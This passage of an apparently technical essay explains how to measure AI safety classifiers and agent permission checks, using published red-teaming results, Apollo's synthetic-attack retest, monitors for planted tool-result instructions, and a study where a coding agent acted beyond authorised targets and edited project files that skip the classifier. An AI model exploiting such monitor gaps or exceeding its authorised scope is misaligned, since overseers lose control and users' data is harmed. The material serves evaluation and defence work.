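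Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared an older system, which judges requests and answers separately, with an "exchange classifier" that reads them together. They adjusted both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, so the relative reduction in refusals on WildChat was zero by design. On Anthropic's own production traffic, the old system refused 0.073% of queries and the new one 0.038%, a reduction of 48%. Some of that difference may come from timing, because the rates cover different weeks, each the first after that system's deployment. Even so, a developer could have reported a reduction of either zero or 48%, depending on which comparison it published.

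Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to look for ways past each system. They recorded a serious vulnerability whenever one attack obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The attackers found 13 vulnerabilities in the old system and 2 in the exchange classifier, a fall of 85%. But they had sent 695,000 queries to the old system and only 226,000 to the new one, so the researchers used vulnerabilities per thousand queries as their main measure. This rate fell from 0.0187 to 0.0089, or by 53%.

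Even the 53% is uncertain. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and each query had the same chance of success, the exchange classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

Counts of false positives can mislead in the same way. If a team's check wrongly blocks 400 actions in one month and 200 in the next, the check may have improved, or the team's agents may have done half as much work.

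### The effect on precision

A relative reduction is much easier to interpret when recall stays the same, because it then gives the gain in precision directly. The odds that a blocked action is dangerous are the base-rate odds times recall / FPR, so dividing the new odds by the old odds removes the base rate:

new odds / old odds = (new recall / old recall) × (old FPR / new FPR)

If *r* is the relative reduction, the new false-positive rate is (1 − *r*) times the old one, so

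new odds / old odds = (new recall / old recall) / (1 − *r*)

For auto mode's second stage, the recall ratio is 0.83 / 0.934, or 0.889, and 1 − *r* is 0.4 / 8.5, or 0.047. The odds multiply by about 19. If the second stage had cost no recall, they would have multiplied by about 21, so the extra misses take away only a small part of the gain in precision. (They matter far more to the team that suffers them.)

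A second stage that releases actions at random reduces recall and the false-positive rate by the same proportion. Its multiplier is 1, so precision doesn't improve.

With recall held fixed, only *r* matters. The next table shows what different reductions do to three starting levels of precision.

| Relative reduction, recall unchanged | Odds multiply by | Precision from 1% | Precision from 17% | Precision from 50% |
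|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% | 29% | 67% |
| 90% | 10 | 9% | 67% | 91% |
| 95% | 20 | 17% | 80% | 95% |
| 99% | 100 | 50% | 95% | 99% |

Raising the reduction in false positives from 95% to 99%, a difference of four percentage points, removes four-fifths of those that remain and multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by another five. At high reductions, the share of false positives that remains is easier to reason with than the share removed.

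A developer holds recall fixed by adjusting the old and new checks to catch the same share of the same dangerous test actions, and then compares their false-positive rates. In some of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues instead set several classifiers to refuse 0.1% of WildChat and compared how many recorded attacks got past each. Anthropic published only one pair of error rates for each stage of auto mode, so outsiders can't compare the stages at equal recall.

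### Gains and losses in the Apollo retest

A percentage reduction in errors shows only the net change, because a new version of a check may correct many old mistakes and make some new ones. This can happen with false positives or with misses, and Apollo Research's retest of auto mode documented it with misses.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data exfiltration and threats related to AI safety. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more context about the workspace. Apollo then tested the new version on a second set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

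The new version caught about half of the held-out attacks that the old one had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the held-out attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, a relative reduction of 42%.

Anthropic gave no separate miss rate for the held-out set. If the old version also missed 12% of that set, the results for 1,000 held-out attacks would look like this.

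| | New version caught | New version missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version caught** | 862 | 18 | 880 |
| **Old version missed** | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **Total** | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |

The new version would make 42 fewer mistakes overall, correcting 60 and adding 18. Its miss rate would be 7.8%, slightly worse than the published 7%. The difference would make sense because the published figure includes the attacks that Anthropic had seen while improving the classifier.

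The update recovers half of the old version's misses but loses 2% of its catches. Because there are many more catches than misses, that 2% can outweigh the recovered misses, and it matters more the better the old version was. With these proportions, the update reduces misses only if the old version missed more than about 3.8% of attacks. If a team's attacks were easier and the old version missed only 2% of them, the miss rate would rise to about 3%.

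The second stage couldn't create new false positives, because it only releases actions. But retraining a classifier or giving it new information may make it block some users' harmless work that it used to allow.

It is unknown whether that happened in the Apollo retest, because neither company published a new false-positive rate. According to Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), a check that steps in as soon as an agent makes a risky change may block too much before any real harm occurs, while one that waits has fewer chances to prevent it.

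### Anthropic's claims about its weapons classifiers

Developers' announcements often give only the relative figure. In September 2025, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* said Anthropic had reduced its weapons classifiers' false positives by a factor of ten since first describing them, and by a factor of two since May. These are relative reductions of 90% and 50%. The announcement gave no rates or recall and didn't say what traffic the company had measured.

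*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post accompanying Cunningham's paper, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries, "an 87% drop" from the original system's 0.38%. The calculation is right, but the two rates measure different things. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the 0.38% was the increase in refusals that the original system caused in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system refused during a month-long trial on production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues didn't sort those refusals into correct and mistaken ones, so the 0.05% may include some harmful queries.

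The paper also includes production refusal rates for three other systems that its researchers built, and these make a large difference to the result.

| System used for comparison | Its refusal rate | Refusals by the new system (0.050%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original system, as reported in 2025 | 0.38% | 87% fewer |
| Researchers' version of the older design | 0.073% | 32% fewer |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 32% more |
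| Earlier two-stage system | 0.036% | 39% more |

The 32% reduction is probably a fairer measure of the new design than the 87%, because it compares two rates of the same kind. But the systems didn't all guard the same model or run in the same weeks.

The last two rows also suggest that refusals had recently gone up. The 0.038% is a tenth of 0.38% and about half of 0.073%, which fits the factors of ten and two in the Sonnet 4.5 announcement, though Anthropic doesn't say that it was describing the same systems. If it was, the reduction shrank from 90% to 87%, and Anthropic presented a slightly worse result as a large improvement in the second announcement.

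Anthropic had good reasons to accept that step. The new system needed roughly a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power, and attackers found only one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand. This rate is some evidence that Anthropic didn't get its low refusal rate by letting more attacks through, though it isn't a false-negative rate. Neither the Sonnet 4.5 announcement nor the next one included a comparable figure.

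*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that an update reduced biology-related "fallbacks" by about 85%. A fallback happens when a classifier fires and a less capable model, Opus 5, answers instead of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so there were many false positives to remove. Anthropic didn't publish the starting rate, so users can't work out how often they will still get a fallback.

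The 85% also covers all fallbacks, including the correct ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 fallbacks at launch were correct and the other 900 were false positives. After the update, 150 fallbacks remain. If the new classifier still catches all 100 harmful queries, false positives have fallen from 900 to 50, or by 94%. If it now misses half of those queries, false positives have fallen from 900 to 100, or by 89%. Fallbacks fall by 85% in both cases, so that figure doesn't show whether the classifier has started to miss harmful queries.

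Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve good or bad ends), but "generally" could mean in 99% of cases or 80%. The classifier should cause far fewer fallbacks for people asking about symptoms or lab results, but Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so a professional biologist may notice little change.

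### How readers judge relative figures

Research on how people understand relative figures comes mostly from medicine. *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 Cochrane review of 35 studies, gives the example of a drug that lowers the three-year risk of hip fracture from 10% to 5%, which can be described as cutting the risk by 50%. People judged the same benefit to be larger when they read the relative reduction than when they read the absolute one, by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, and they were more willing to adopt the treatment, by an average of 0.66. Health professionals were as susceptible to this effect as patients.

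The evidence for an effect on persuasion is stronger than the evidence for an effect on perceived size, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.79. Readers understood the two formats about equally well, so confusion about relative figures alone doesn't explain the problem. None of the studies measured what people did afterwards.

Relative reductions may exaggerate improvements more for checks with low error rates. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, notes that relative reductions look larger than absolute ones, particularly when the starting risk is small.

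*The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* (Farmer, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that closely resembles the choice between auto mode's two stages. Researchers asked doctors whether a new drug was effective. The drug reduced deaths but had more side effects than existing ones. When the doctors read that it lowered mortality by 2 percentage points, 68% agreed that it was effective, compared with 94% when they read the same benefit as a relative reduction. A developer who reads "95% fewer false positives" may similarly give too little thought to the lost recall.

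Farmer and colleagues ran an experiment on the BBC News website. One group of readers read that eating mushrooms lowered the chance of mild cognitive impairment by 50%, and another read that it lowered the chance from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. The researchers asked some of the first group to guess the two underlying risks. The median guesses were 17 and 9 in 100, close to the actual figures, but individual guesses were often far off. For the higher risk, the average error was 16 points, compared with under 6 among readers who had seen the actual numbers and only had to remember them.

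The second group had the easier task. More importantly for developers, readers rated the story with the actual numbers as no less interesting and no harder to follow. People who read about a classifier will probably guess worse than the BBC's readers did, because most adults have some idea of how common memory problems are, but few could say whether a typical false-positive rate is 10% or 0.1%.

Many people can't work out an absolute change from a relative reduction, even when they are also given the starting rate. In a study of patients that Farmer and colleagues cite, only 28% could identify the absolute benefit from the starting risk and the relative change. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, a trial about statins, cites a review in which people judged a treatment more accurately when they were given the outcome percentages with and without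 it. For auto mode, that means writing that the false positive rate fell "from 8.5% to 0.4%".

Doctors sometimes use a different absolute measure, the number of patients they must treat for one to benefit. For the hip-fracture drug, it is 20. By the same measure, auto mode's second stage avoids one wrong block for about every 12 harmless actions, while the other check's improvement from 0.2% to 0.01% avoids one for about every 530. This measure shows the difference between the two improvements clearly, but the Cochrane review found that readers understood it less well than relative or absolute reductions.

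### Comparing sites of different sizes

Cochrane's reviewers see strong logical arguments against giving relative figures alone, because readers can't use them to weigh benefits fairly against harms. Relative figures can still be useful alongside the rates. If one team's agents take 10,000 harmless actions a month and another's take a million, auto mode's second stage would prevent 810 wrong blocks for the first team and 81,000 for the second. Those counts differ mostly because of the teams' size. The relative reduction is 95% for both, so it is better for comparing how the second stage performed for each team.

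Relative reductions also don't depend on which denominator the developer chooses, as long as it is the same before and after. In Codex, about 720 of every 10,000 actions reach the reviewer. Suppose that out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer wrongly denies 70 and a new version wrongly denies 35. The absolute reduction is about 0.49 percentage points as a share of the 7,200 reviewed actions, but 0.035 points as a share of all actions. The relative reduction is 50% in both cases.

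A team may be able to estimate the relative reduction without labeling any actions, by measuring how much total blocks fall. In the running example, the filter blocks about 8,585 actions and the full pipeline about 483, a 94% reduction. This is close to the 95% reduction in false positives because nearly all of the filter's blocks are wrong. The estimate is inaccurate when dangerous actions are common. At a base rate of 10%, more than half of the filter's blocks would be correct, and the second stage would reduce total blocks by only 49% while still reducing false positives by 95%.

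## Thresholds, summary scores and the cost of each error

Auto mode lowers its false-positive rate with a second stage, but many checks can do so more simply, by raising a threshold. These checks score each action for how dangerous it looks and block every action that scores above the threshold. A higher threshold blocks fewer harmless actions, but usually fewer dangerous ones too, so recall usually falls along with the false-positive rate.

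Anthropic published error rates for only two settings of auto mode, so a simulated classifier is better for showing the whole range of settings. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated several classifiers by drawing random scores. In their "excellent" classifier, scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 for negative cases and 3 for positive cases, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The next table applies this classifier to the running example, with its assumed 100 dangerous actions in 100,000.

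| Threshold | Recall | FPR | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 98 | 15,850 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 84 | 2,270 | 3.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.13% | 50 | 135 | 27% |
| 4 | 15.9% | 0.003% | 16 | 3 | 83% |

The scores are the same in every row. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 avoids about 2,140 wrong blocks and lets 34 more dangerous actions through. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrong block.

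### The ROC curve and its area

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the check blocks nothing, and ends at the top right, where it blocks everything. Blocking at random gives a straight diagonal between those corners. A good check's curve climbs steeply at the left, because the check can catch most dangerous actions while blocking few harmless ones.

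Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which is 0.5 for random blocking and 1 for a perfect check. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Flores and colleagues reviewed machine-learning papers from three conferences and found that this area was the most common measure at the one on health and the second most common, after accuracy, at the other two.

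The "excellent" classifier has an area of 0.98, but if its threshold were set to match the full pipeline's false-positive rate of 0.4%, it would catch only 64% of dangerous actions, compared with the pipeline's 83%. The area barely reflects this weakness because it gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0% to 100%, and rates below 0.4% take up only 0.4% of the plot's width. A check that caught nothing at false-positive rates below 5% and everything above that would have an area of 0.95, but in the running example it would have to block about 5,000 harmless actions to catch any dangerous ones.

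Two checks with the same area under the ROC curve can also differ greatly at low false-positive rates. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two checks that each had an area of 0.8. Based on the score distributions they used, at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, one would catch 25% of dangerous actions and the other would catch 1.6%.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap in monitors that use a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. In one test, a monitor predicted whether an agent would carry out an instruction planted in a tool result the agent had just read. One version had a ROC area of 0.92, but at a threshold Gao set on separate data to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction.

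The two results aren't perfectly comparable, because the area is for single attempts, while each case pools ten attempts at the same task. There were also 38 cases, just short of the 40 that Gao had planned for. The gap was smaller but still large on two other benchmarks, where the best monitors had areas of 0.96 and 0.93 but caught only 64% and 72% of positive cases at thresholds set for 5% false alarms.

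Improving the area can make a check worse in use. When Gao trained one monitor specifically for false-positive rates below 10%, its area fell from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the threshold set for 10%, recall rose from 78% to 81% and the false-positive rate fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This example doesn't show that such training reliably helps, because Gao had already seen the test results, and a similar attempt aimed at 5% reduced recall from 72% to 57%.

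### Precision-recall curves and the dispute about them

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Precision depends on the base rate, so the curve does too. Blocking at random gives a flat line at the base rate, which is 0.1% in the running example.

Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer the precision-recall plot to the ROC plot when positive cases are rare. In their simulation, a classifier flagged 500 of 1,000 positive cases and 160 of 1,000 negative ones at one threshold. With 10,000 negative cases, it flagged 1,600 of them. The point on the ROC curve stayed the same, but precision dropped from 76% to 24%.

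They also retested five programs that search for genes of a certain kind, using a set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the largest ROC area, 0.886, had a precision-recall area of only 0.054. This area is the average precision across all levels of recall, so most of the candidates the program picked would be wrong. Another program had the largest precision-recall area, 0.106, but a ROC area of 0.772, so a researcher's choice of program would depend on which area they used.

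McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the common belief that the area under the precision-recall curve is generally a better measure for rare classes than the area under the ROC curve. They searched over 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

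Their argument starts by writing both areas as averages. Set the threshold at the score of each dangerous action in turn, and record the false-positive rate and the precision each time. Then

ROC area = 1 − average false-positive rate

precision-recall area = average precision

An improved check might swap the order of a harmless action and a dangerous one scored just below it. McDermott and colleagues prove that the swap adds the same amount to the ROC area wherever the pair is in the ranking. It adds more to the precision-recall area when the pair is near the top. The two areas therefore weight mistakes differently, and a low base rate doesn't determine which mistakes matter most.

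They recommend the ROC area when misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, because users will then set a low threshold, and ranking mistakes among the highest scores won't affect who is missed. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive, as in choosing molecules for laboratory tests.

They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour groups with a higher base rate. In a simulation with two groups, one with 5% positive cases and one with 1%, choosing improvements by this area mainly helped the 5% group. In the more realistic version of the simulation, the ROC area for the 1% group fell. A developer who tuned a check this way might improve it for teams whose agents take dangerous actions more often, such as those working on live servers, and neglect teams whose agents rarely take them.

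The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Saito and Rehmsmeier mainly defend the precision-recall plot as a way to see how a classifier will perform in practice. McDermott and colleagues accept that the curve can be informative but object to choosing models automatically by the area under it.

Their advice about very harmful misses doesn't carry over easily to checks on agents, though, because it assumes a low threshold, and the best threshold is higher when dangerous actions are rare. Even if a miss were 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the best threshold for the "excellent" classifier in the running example would be about 2.3, where it blocks only 1.2% of harmless actions. The top of the ranking still matters, so the ROC area could be a poor guide even when misses are much worse than wrong blocks. A developer who knows roughly what false-positive rate users will accept can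 avoid both areas and read recall from the curve at that rate.

### F1, balanced accuracy and the Matthews coefficient

Other summary scores combine the errors at a single threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of recall and specificity:

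balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

The Matthews correlation coefficient measures how closely the check's decisions follow the reference labels. It is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for random decisions and −1 if every decision is wrong:

Matthews coefficient = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

In the running example, these scores disagree about which check is better.

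| | F1 | Balanced accuracy | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never block | 0 | 50% | undefined (0 / 0) |
| Filter alone | 0.02 | 92.5% | 0.10 |
| Full pipeline | 0.28 | 91.3% | 0.38 |

The full pipeline scores far better than the filter on F1 and the Matthews coefficient, but slightly worse on balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, so the filter's 8,490 wrong blocks count only as a false-positive rate of 8.5%. The other two scores depend on precision, which is much higher for the pipeline.

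F1 and the Matthews coefficient therefore depend on the share of dangerous actions in the test set. If half of the test actions were dangerous, F1 would be 0.93 for the filter and 0.91 for the pipeline, and the Matthews coefficients would be 0.85 and 0.84. The filter would then score higher on all three measures. If a developer reports an F1 of 0.93 without giving the share of dangerous test actions, readers learn very little about how the check will perform in use.

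Chicco and Jurman (2020) argue in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that the MCC is more reliable than F1 or accuracy because it is high only when a classifier does well in all four cells of the two-by-two table. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) extend the comparison to balanced accuracy in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, and Chicco and Jurman (2023) extend it to the area under the ROC curve in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*.

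A team can't tell from a Matthews coefficient of 0.38 how many dangerous actions will get through or how often the check will interrupt its work. Saito and Rehmsmeier similarly call precision easier to interpret than F1 or the Matthews coefficient. The Matthews coefficient does account for true negatives, which F1 ignores, and a high value is hard to get by accident.

### Putting a price on a miss

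The disagreement comes from how each score weighs the two errors, so it helps to choose the weights openly. Let a wrong block cost 1 and a miss cost *k*. The total cost of a check's errors is then

cost = FP + *k* × FN

The next table gives this cost for the running example, in units of one wrong block.

| Cost of a miss (*k*) | Never block | Full pipeline | Filter alone | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
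| 1 | 100 | 417 | 8,498 | Never block |
| 10 | 1,000 | 570 | 8,558 | Full pipeline |
| 100 | 10,000 | 2,100 | 9,152 | Full pipeline |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 17,400 | 15,092 | Filter alone |

If a miss is *k* times as bad as a wrong block, never blocking does as much harm as 100*k* wrong blocks, and the full pipeline does as much as about 400 + 17*k*. The two are equal when *k* is about 4.8, and below that never blocking does the least harm. The full pipeline does the least harm from there up to about 780, which is the number of wrong blocks that the second stage avoids for each extra miss. The filter alone is best between 780 and about 13,850, and blocking everything is best above that.

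Accuracy counts every error once, so it assumes that *k* = 1. The price built into balanced accuracy takes one more step to find. Balanced accuracy falls short of 100% by half the sum of the two error rates:

1 − balanced accuracy = ½ × (FN / *pN* + FP / (1 − *p*)*N*)

Multiplying the right-hand side by 2(1 − *p*)*N* gives FP + FN × (1 − *p*) / *p*. This is the cost formula with *k* = (1 − *p*) / *p*, which is 999 in the running example. Peirce's score, recall minus the false-positive rate, implies the same *k* because it equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1.

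If a check catches one more dangerous action, its F1 stays the same when it also blocks 2 / F1 − 1 more harmless ones, or about 6 for the full pipeline. The Matthews coefficient has no single equivalent number, but for small changes to the pipeline, about 11 more wrong blocks offset one more catch.

| Measure | Built-in cost of a miss | Best of the three checks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | Never block |
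| F1 | about 6 | Full pipeline |
| Matthews coefficient | about 11 | Full pipeline |
| Balanced accuracy | 999 | Filter alone |

The weight each score gives a miss relative to a wrong block explains every ranking, but none of these weights is based on the harm a miss would do to the team. The weight in balanced accuracy can be especially odd because it depends on the base rate. If a team switched to a more careful agent and the base rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, a miss would go from counting as much as 999 wrong blocks to counting as much as 9,999, although losing a database would be no worse than before.

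When a check estimates the probability that an action is dangerous, *k* also determines the threshold. Suppose that the probability is *q*. Blocking the action costs 1 − *q* on average, because it is a mistake only if the action is harmless. Allowing it costs *kq*. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

*q* > 1 / (1 + *k*)

If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, the check should block any action with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. This threshold works only if the check's probability estimates are accurate. Flores and colleagues argue for wider use of measures that test this accuracy, such as the Brier score and log loss. They found the Brier score in fewer than 15% of the papers they reviewed and log loss in fewer than 5%.

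### When nobody knows the price

One objection is that nobody can know *k* for rare, severe harm. On Anthropic's severity scale, a miss could be anything from an overwritten scratch file to the leak of a company's entire source code.

The average *k* is sensitive to the worst cases. Suppose that 90 of the 100 dangerous actions would each do as much harm as 10 wrong blocks, and the other 10 as much as 1,000. The average *k* is then 109, and the full pipeline does the least total harm. If those 10 actions would each do as much harm as 10,000 wrong blocks, the average is 1,009 and the filter does the least. The choice therefore depends on how harmful the worst actions are, which is the number the team knows least about.

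A team may not need an exact value for *k*, the number of wrong blocks it considers as bad as one miss. Of the three checks, the full pipeline has the least total harm from errors for any *k* between 4.8 and 780, so a team that puts *k* somewhere between 20 and 200 can choose it without a more precise estimate. A developer can publish this range alongside the error rates so that readers can check whether their own value of *k* falls inside it.

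The range moves with the base rate, however.

| Base rate (assumed) | The full pipeline is cheapest when *k* is between |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 and 77 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 and 780 |
| 0.01% | 48 and 7,800 |

A team that knew only that its base rate was between 0.01% and 1% could be sure of the pipeline only if *k* was between 48 and 77.

The base rate and *k* matter mainly through their product. At all three base rates, the pipeline's errors do the least harm when, if nothing stopped them, the dangerous actions among 100,000 would together do as much harm as about 480 to 78,000 wrong blocks. If a wrong block wastes one minute, that is about 8 to 1,300 hours of damage. A team with good records of past incidents may be able to estimate the total harm from dangerous actions without knowing either the base rate or the harm from a typical miss, but the records won't help with a disaster that hasn't happened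 yet.

Another approach is to set a maximum false-positive rate and report recall at that rate. Gao describes this as choosing the threshold with the highest recall among those within the limit. A limit of 1%, for example, rules out using the filter alone, while the pipeline meets it with a recall of 83%. A developer can learn how many wrong blocks users will tolerate by observing when users turn the check off, which is much easier than estimating the harm from a leaked password.

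The limit still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a wrong block. In the running example, a team that rules out the filter with such a limit has in effect decided that a miss is less bad than about 780 wrong blocks. A fixed limit is useful for comparing checks, since everyone can use the same one, but a team can't use it to decide whether 83% recall is good enough for an agent with access to its live database.

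### A threshold with a guarantee

To keep the false-positive rate within a limit, a developer has to choose a threshold using a small number of labelled examples. The simplest method is to try many thresholds and keep the one that catches as many dangerous actions as possible while staying just within the limit. But some of the harmless examples will have scored low by luck, so the false-positive rate in use can easily be higher.

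Conformal risk control adds a small safety margin to correct for this. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use it to monitor text while a language model is writing it. A separate model, the verifier, scores how safe the text looks after each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold. To choose the threshold, the researchers run the monitor on examples with known labels. If *F* of *n* harmless examples set off a false alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

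(*F* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ limit

They then pick the acceptable threshold that raises the most alarms. The formula adds one imaginary harmless example and counts it as a false alarm. With 1,000 harmless examples and a limit of 0.4%, the monitor can raise at most three false alarms, because 4 / 1,001 is just under 0.4%. With fewer than 249 harmless examples, even a threshold with no false alarms fails the test.

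The guarantee holds because the next harmless example, if it comes from the same source as the *n* earlier ones, is equally likely to take any place when all *n* + 1 are ranked by how suspicious they look. Ignoring ties, its chance of being among the *F* + 1 most suspicious is therefore (*F* + 1) / (*n* + 1).

The same method can use dangerous examples to limit misses instead. Anthropic's test had 52 real overeager actions. A set of that size could support a limit of 5% if the check missed at most one, but it could not support a limit below about 1.9%. A limit of 1% would need at least 99 examples. The developer has to choose which error to limit, because a threshold low enough to prevent misses may cause far too many false alarms.

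The limit holds on average over all the sets of examples a developer might draw, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that exceeds it. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that keeps this risk below a chosen level, but it needs more data. Gao set thresholds with 95% confidence. For a limit of 5%, this takes at least 59 harmless cases, while the average guarantee takes at least 19. (If the true rate were above 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 59 cases would be under 0.95⁵⁹, or just below 5%.) For a limit of 0.4%, the minimums are 748 and 249. One of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless cases, so Gao set no threshold for it.

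Keeping false alarms within a limit doesn't guarantee good recall. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that Schirmer's monitor caught about 80% of one model's wrong solutions to maths problems with the limit at 20%. It caught 99.5% on a collection of harmful outputs for which the verifier had been specially trained, but only 32% on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. A more complex method caught 54% on those conversations. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the quality of the scores a monitor receives limits how well it can perform.

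A 20% limit would also be far too high for most coding agents, even though it applies to a whole output rather than a single action. *CORA* (2026) applies a conformal threshold to each action of an agent that operates a phone. The agent carries out low-risk taps and keystrokes immediately, while a second component examines the risky ones and can stop the agent or ask the user to confirm.

All these guarantees depend on the actions in use resembling the examples used to set the threshold. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), conformal methods exceeded their limit in 14 of 16 runs where the data had changed. A monitor that withheld any output it couldn't certify stayed within the limit in all 16, but it required feedback afterwards on whether each output, including the withheld ones, had been acceptable. For a coding agent, someone would have to label the blocked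 actions as well as the allowed ones.

Gao's thresholds for a 10% limit had the same problem. On new tasks, three monitors raised false alarms in 18.7% to 20% of cases. For the monitor at 18.7%, Gao calculated that a rate at least that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the new tasks had been like the old ones. A coding agent's actions can change whenever its developer releases a new model or its user connects a new tool, so a team relying on such a guarantee would need to collect new examples and set the threshold again.

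## How test data, labels and sample size change the measured rates

Auto mode's error rates also vary widely between tests. Anthropic reported a false-negative rate of 17% at launch, and an outside team measured 81% a few weeks later.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 128 prompts that ask Claude Code to do routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services or deleting stored files. Each prompt makes the user's aim clear but leaves room for the agent to go too far. For example, an agent told to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" finds several jobs with similar names, some belonging to other people. The prompts vary in how explicit they are, how many targets they could match and how much damage a mistake would do.

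The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked in isolated containers with simulated tools. It attempted 253 actions that would change something. A fixed rule defined which targets each prompt authorised, and Claude Opus labelled an action dangerous if it affected anything outside those targets.

| | Dangerous action | Harmless action |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 27 | 22 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 115 | 89 |

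Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions, a false-negative rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 19.8%. It therefore blocked 19% of the dangerous actions and 20% of the harmless ones, which is about as good as blocking a fifth of all actions at random.

The totals hide large differences between the four kinds of task.

| Task | Dangerous actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
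|---|---|---|
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Deleting stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |

Auto mode did distinguish dangerous from harmless actions when the agent was cancelling jobs. But most of the dangerous actions came from the storage tasks, where it blocked very few, and most of the wrong blocks came from restarting services. (Ji and colleagues give the false-positive rate for restarts as 29.5%, which is 13 divided by all 44 actions. Divided by the 40 harmless ones, it is 32.5%.)

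Auto mode also made little difference to how many whole tasks the agent completed safely. It completed 38 of 128 (29.7%) with no permission checks and 42 (32.8%) with auto mode. Each prompt ran only once in each mode, so a difference of four tasks could easily be chance.

### File edits that skip the classifier

Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) were file edits inside the project directory, which auto mode allows without sending them to the classifier. Separating them from the other 160 changes both error rates.

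| | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 115 / 142 = 81.0% | 22 / 111 = 19.8% |
| 160 actions the classifier judged | 64 / 91 = 70.3% | 22 / 69 = 31.9% |
| 93 file edits it never judged | 51 / 51 = 100% | 0 / 42 = 0% |

The exempt edits raise the overall false-negative rate and lower the overall false-positive rate. They also explain much of the good result for cancelling jobs, because 40 of the 57 harmless actions there were edits. Among the job actions the classifier judged, it blocked 15 of 30 dangerous ones and 6 of 17 harmless ones.

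This coverage gap accounts for about 11 of the 64 percentage points between Anthropic's 17% and Ji's 81%. Counting only the judged actions still leaves the other 53.

The agent often edited files because it couldn't find the usual command. The simulated environment kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in project files, so the agent changed the lists directly. On a real storage service, editing a local file usually wouldn't delete anything. But Ji and colleagues point out that some teams keep the description of their servers in project files and later run a command that makes the servers match, so a bad edit to those files can do real damage.

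According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, edits in the working directory skip the classifier, except for writes to protected locations such as Git's own records and shell startup files. By default, the classifier blocks applying an infrastructure plan that destroys resources, so it may catch a dangerous edit when the plan is applied. A test that scores each action separately would still count the edit as a miss.

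### Why the judged actions were harder

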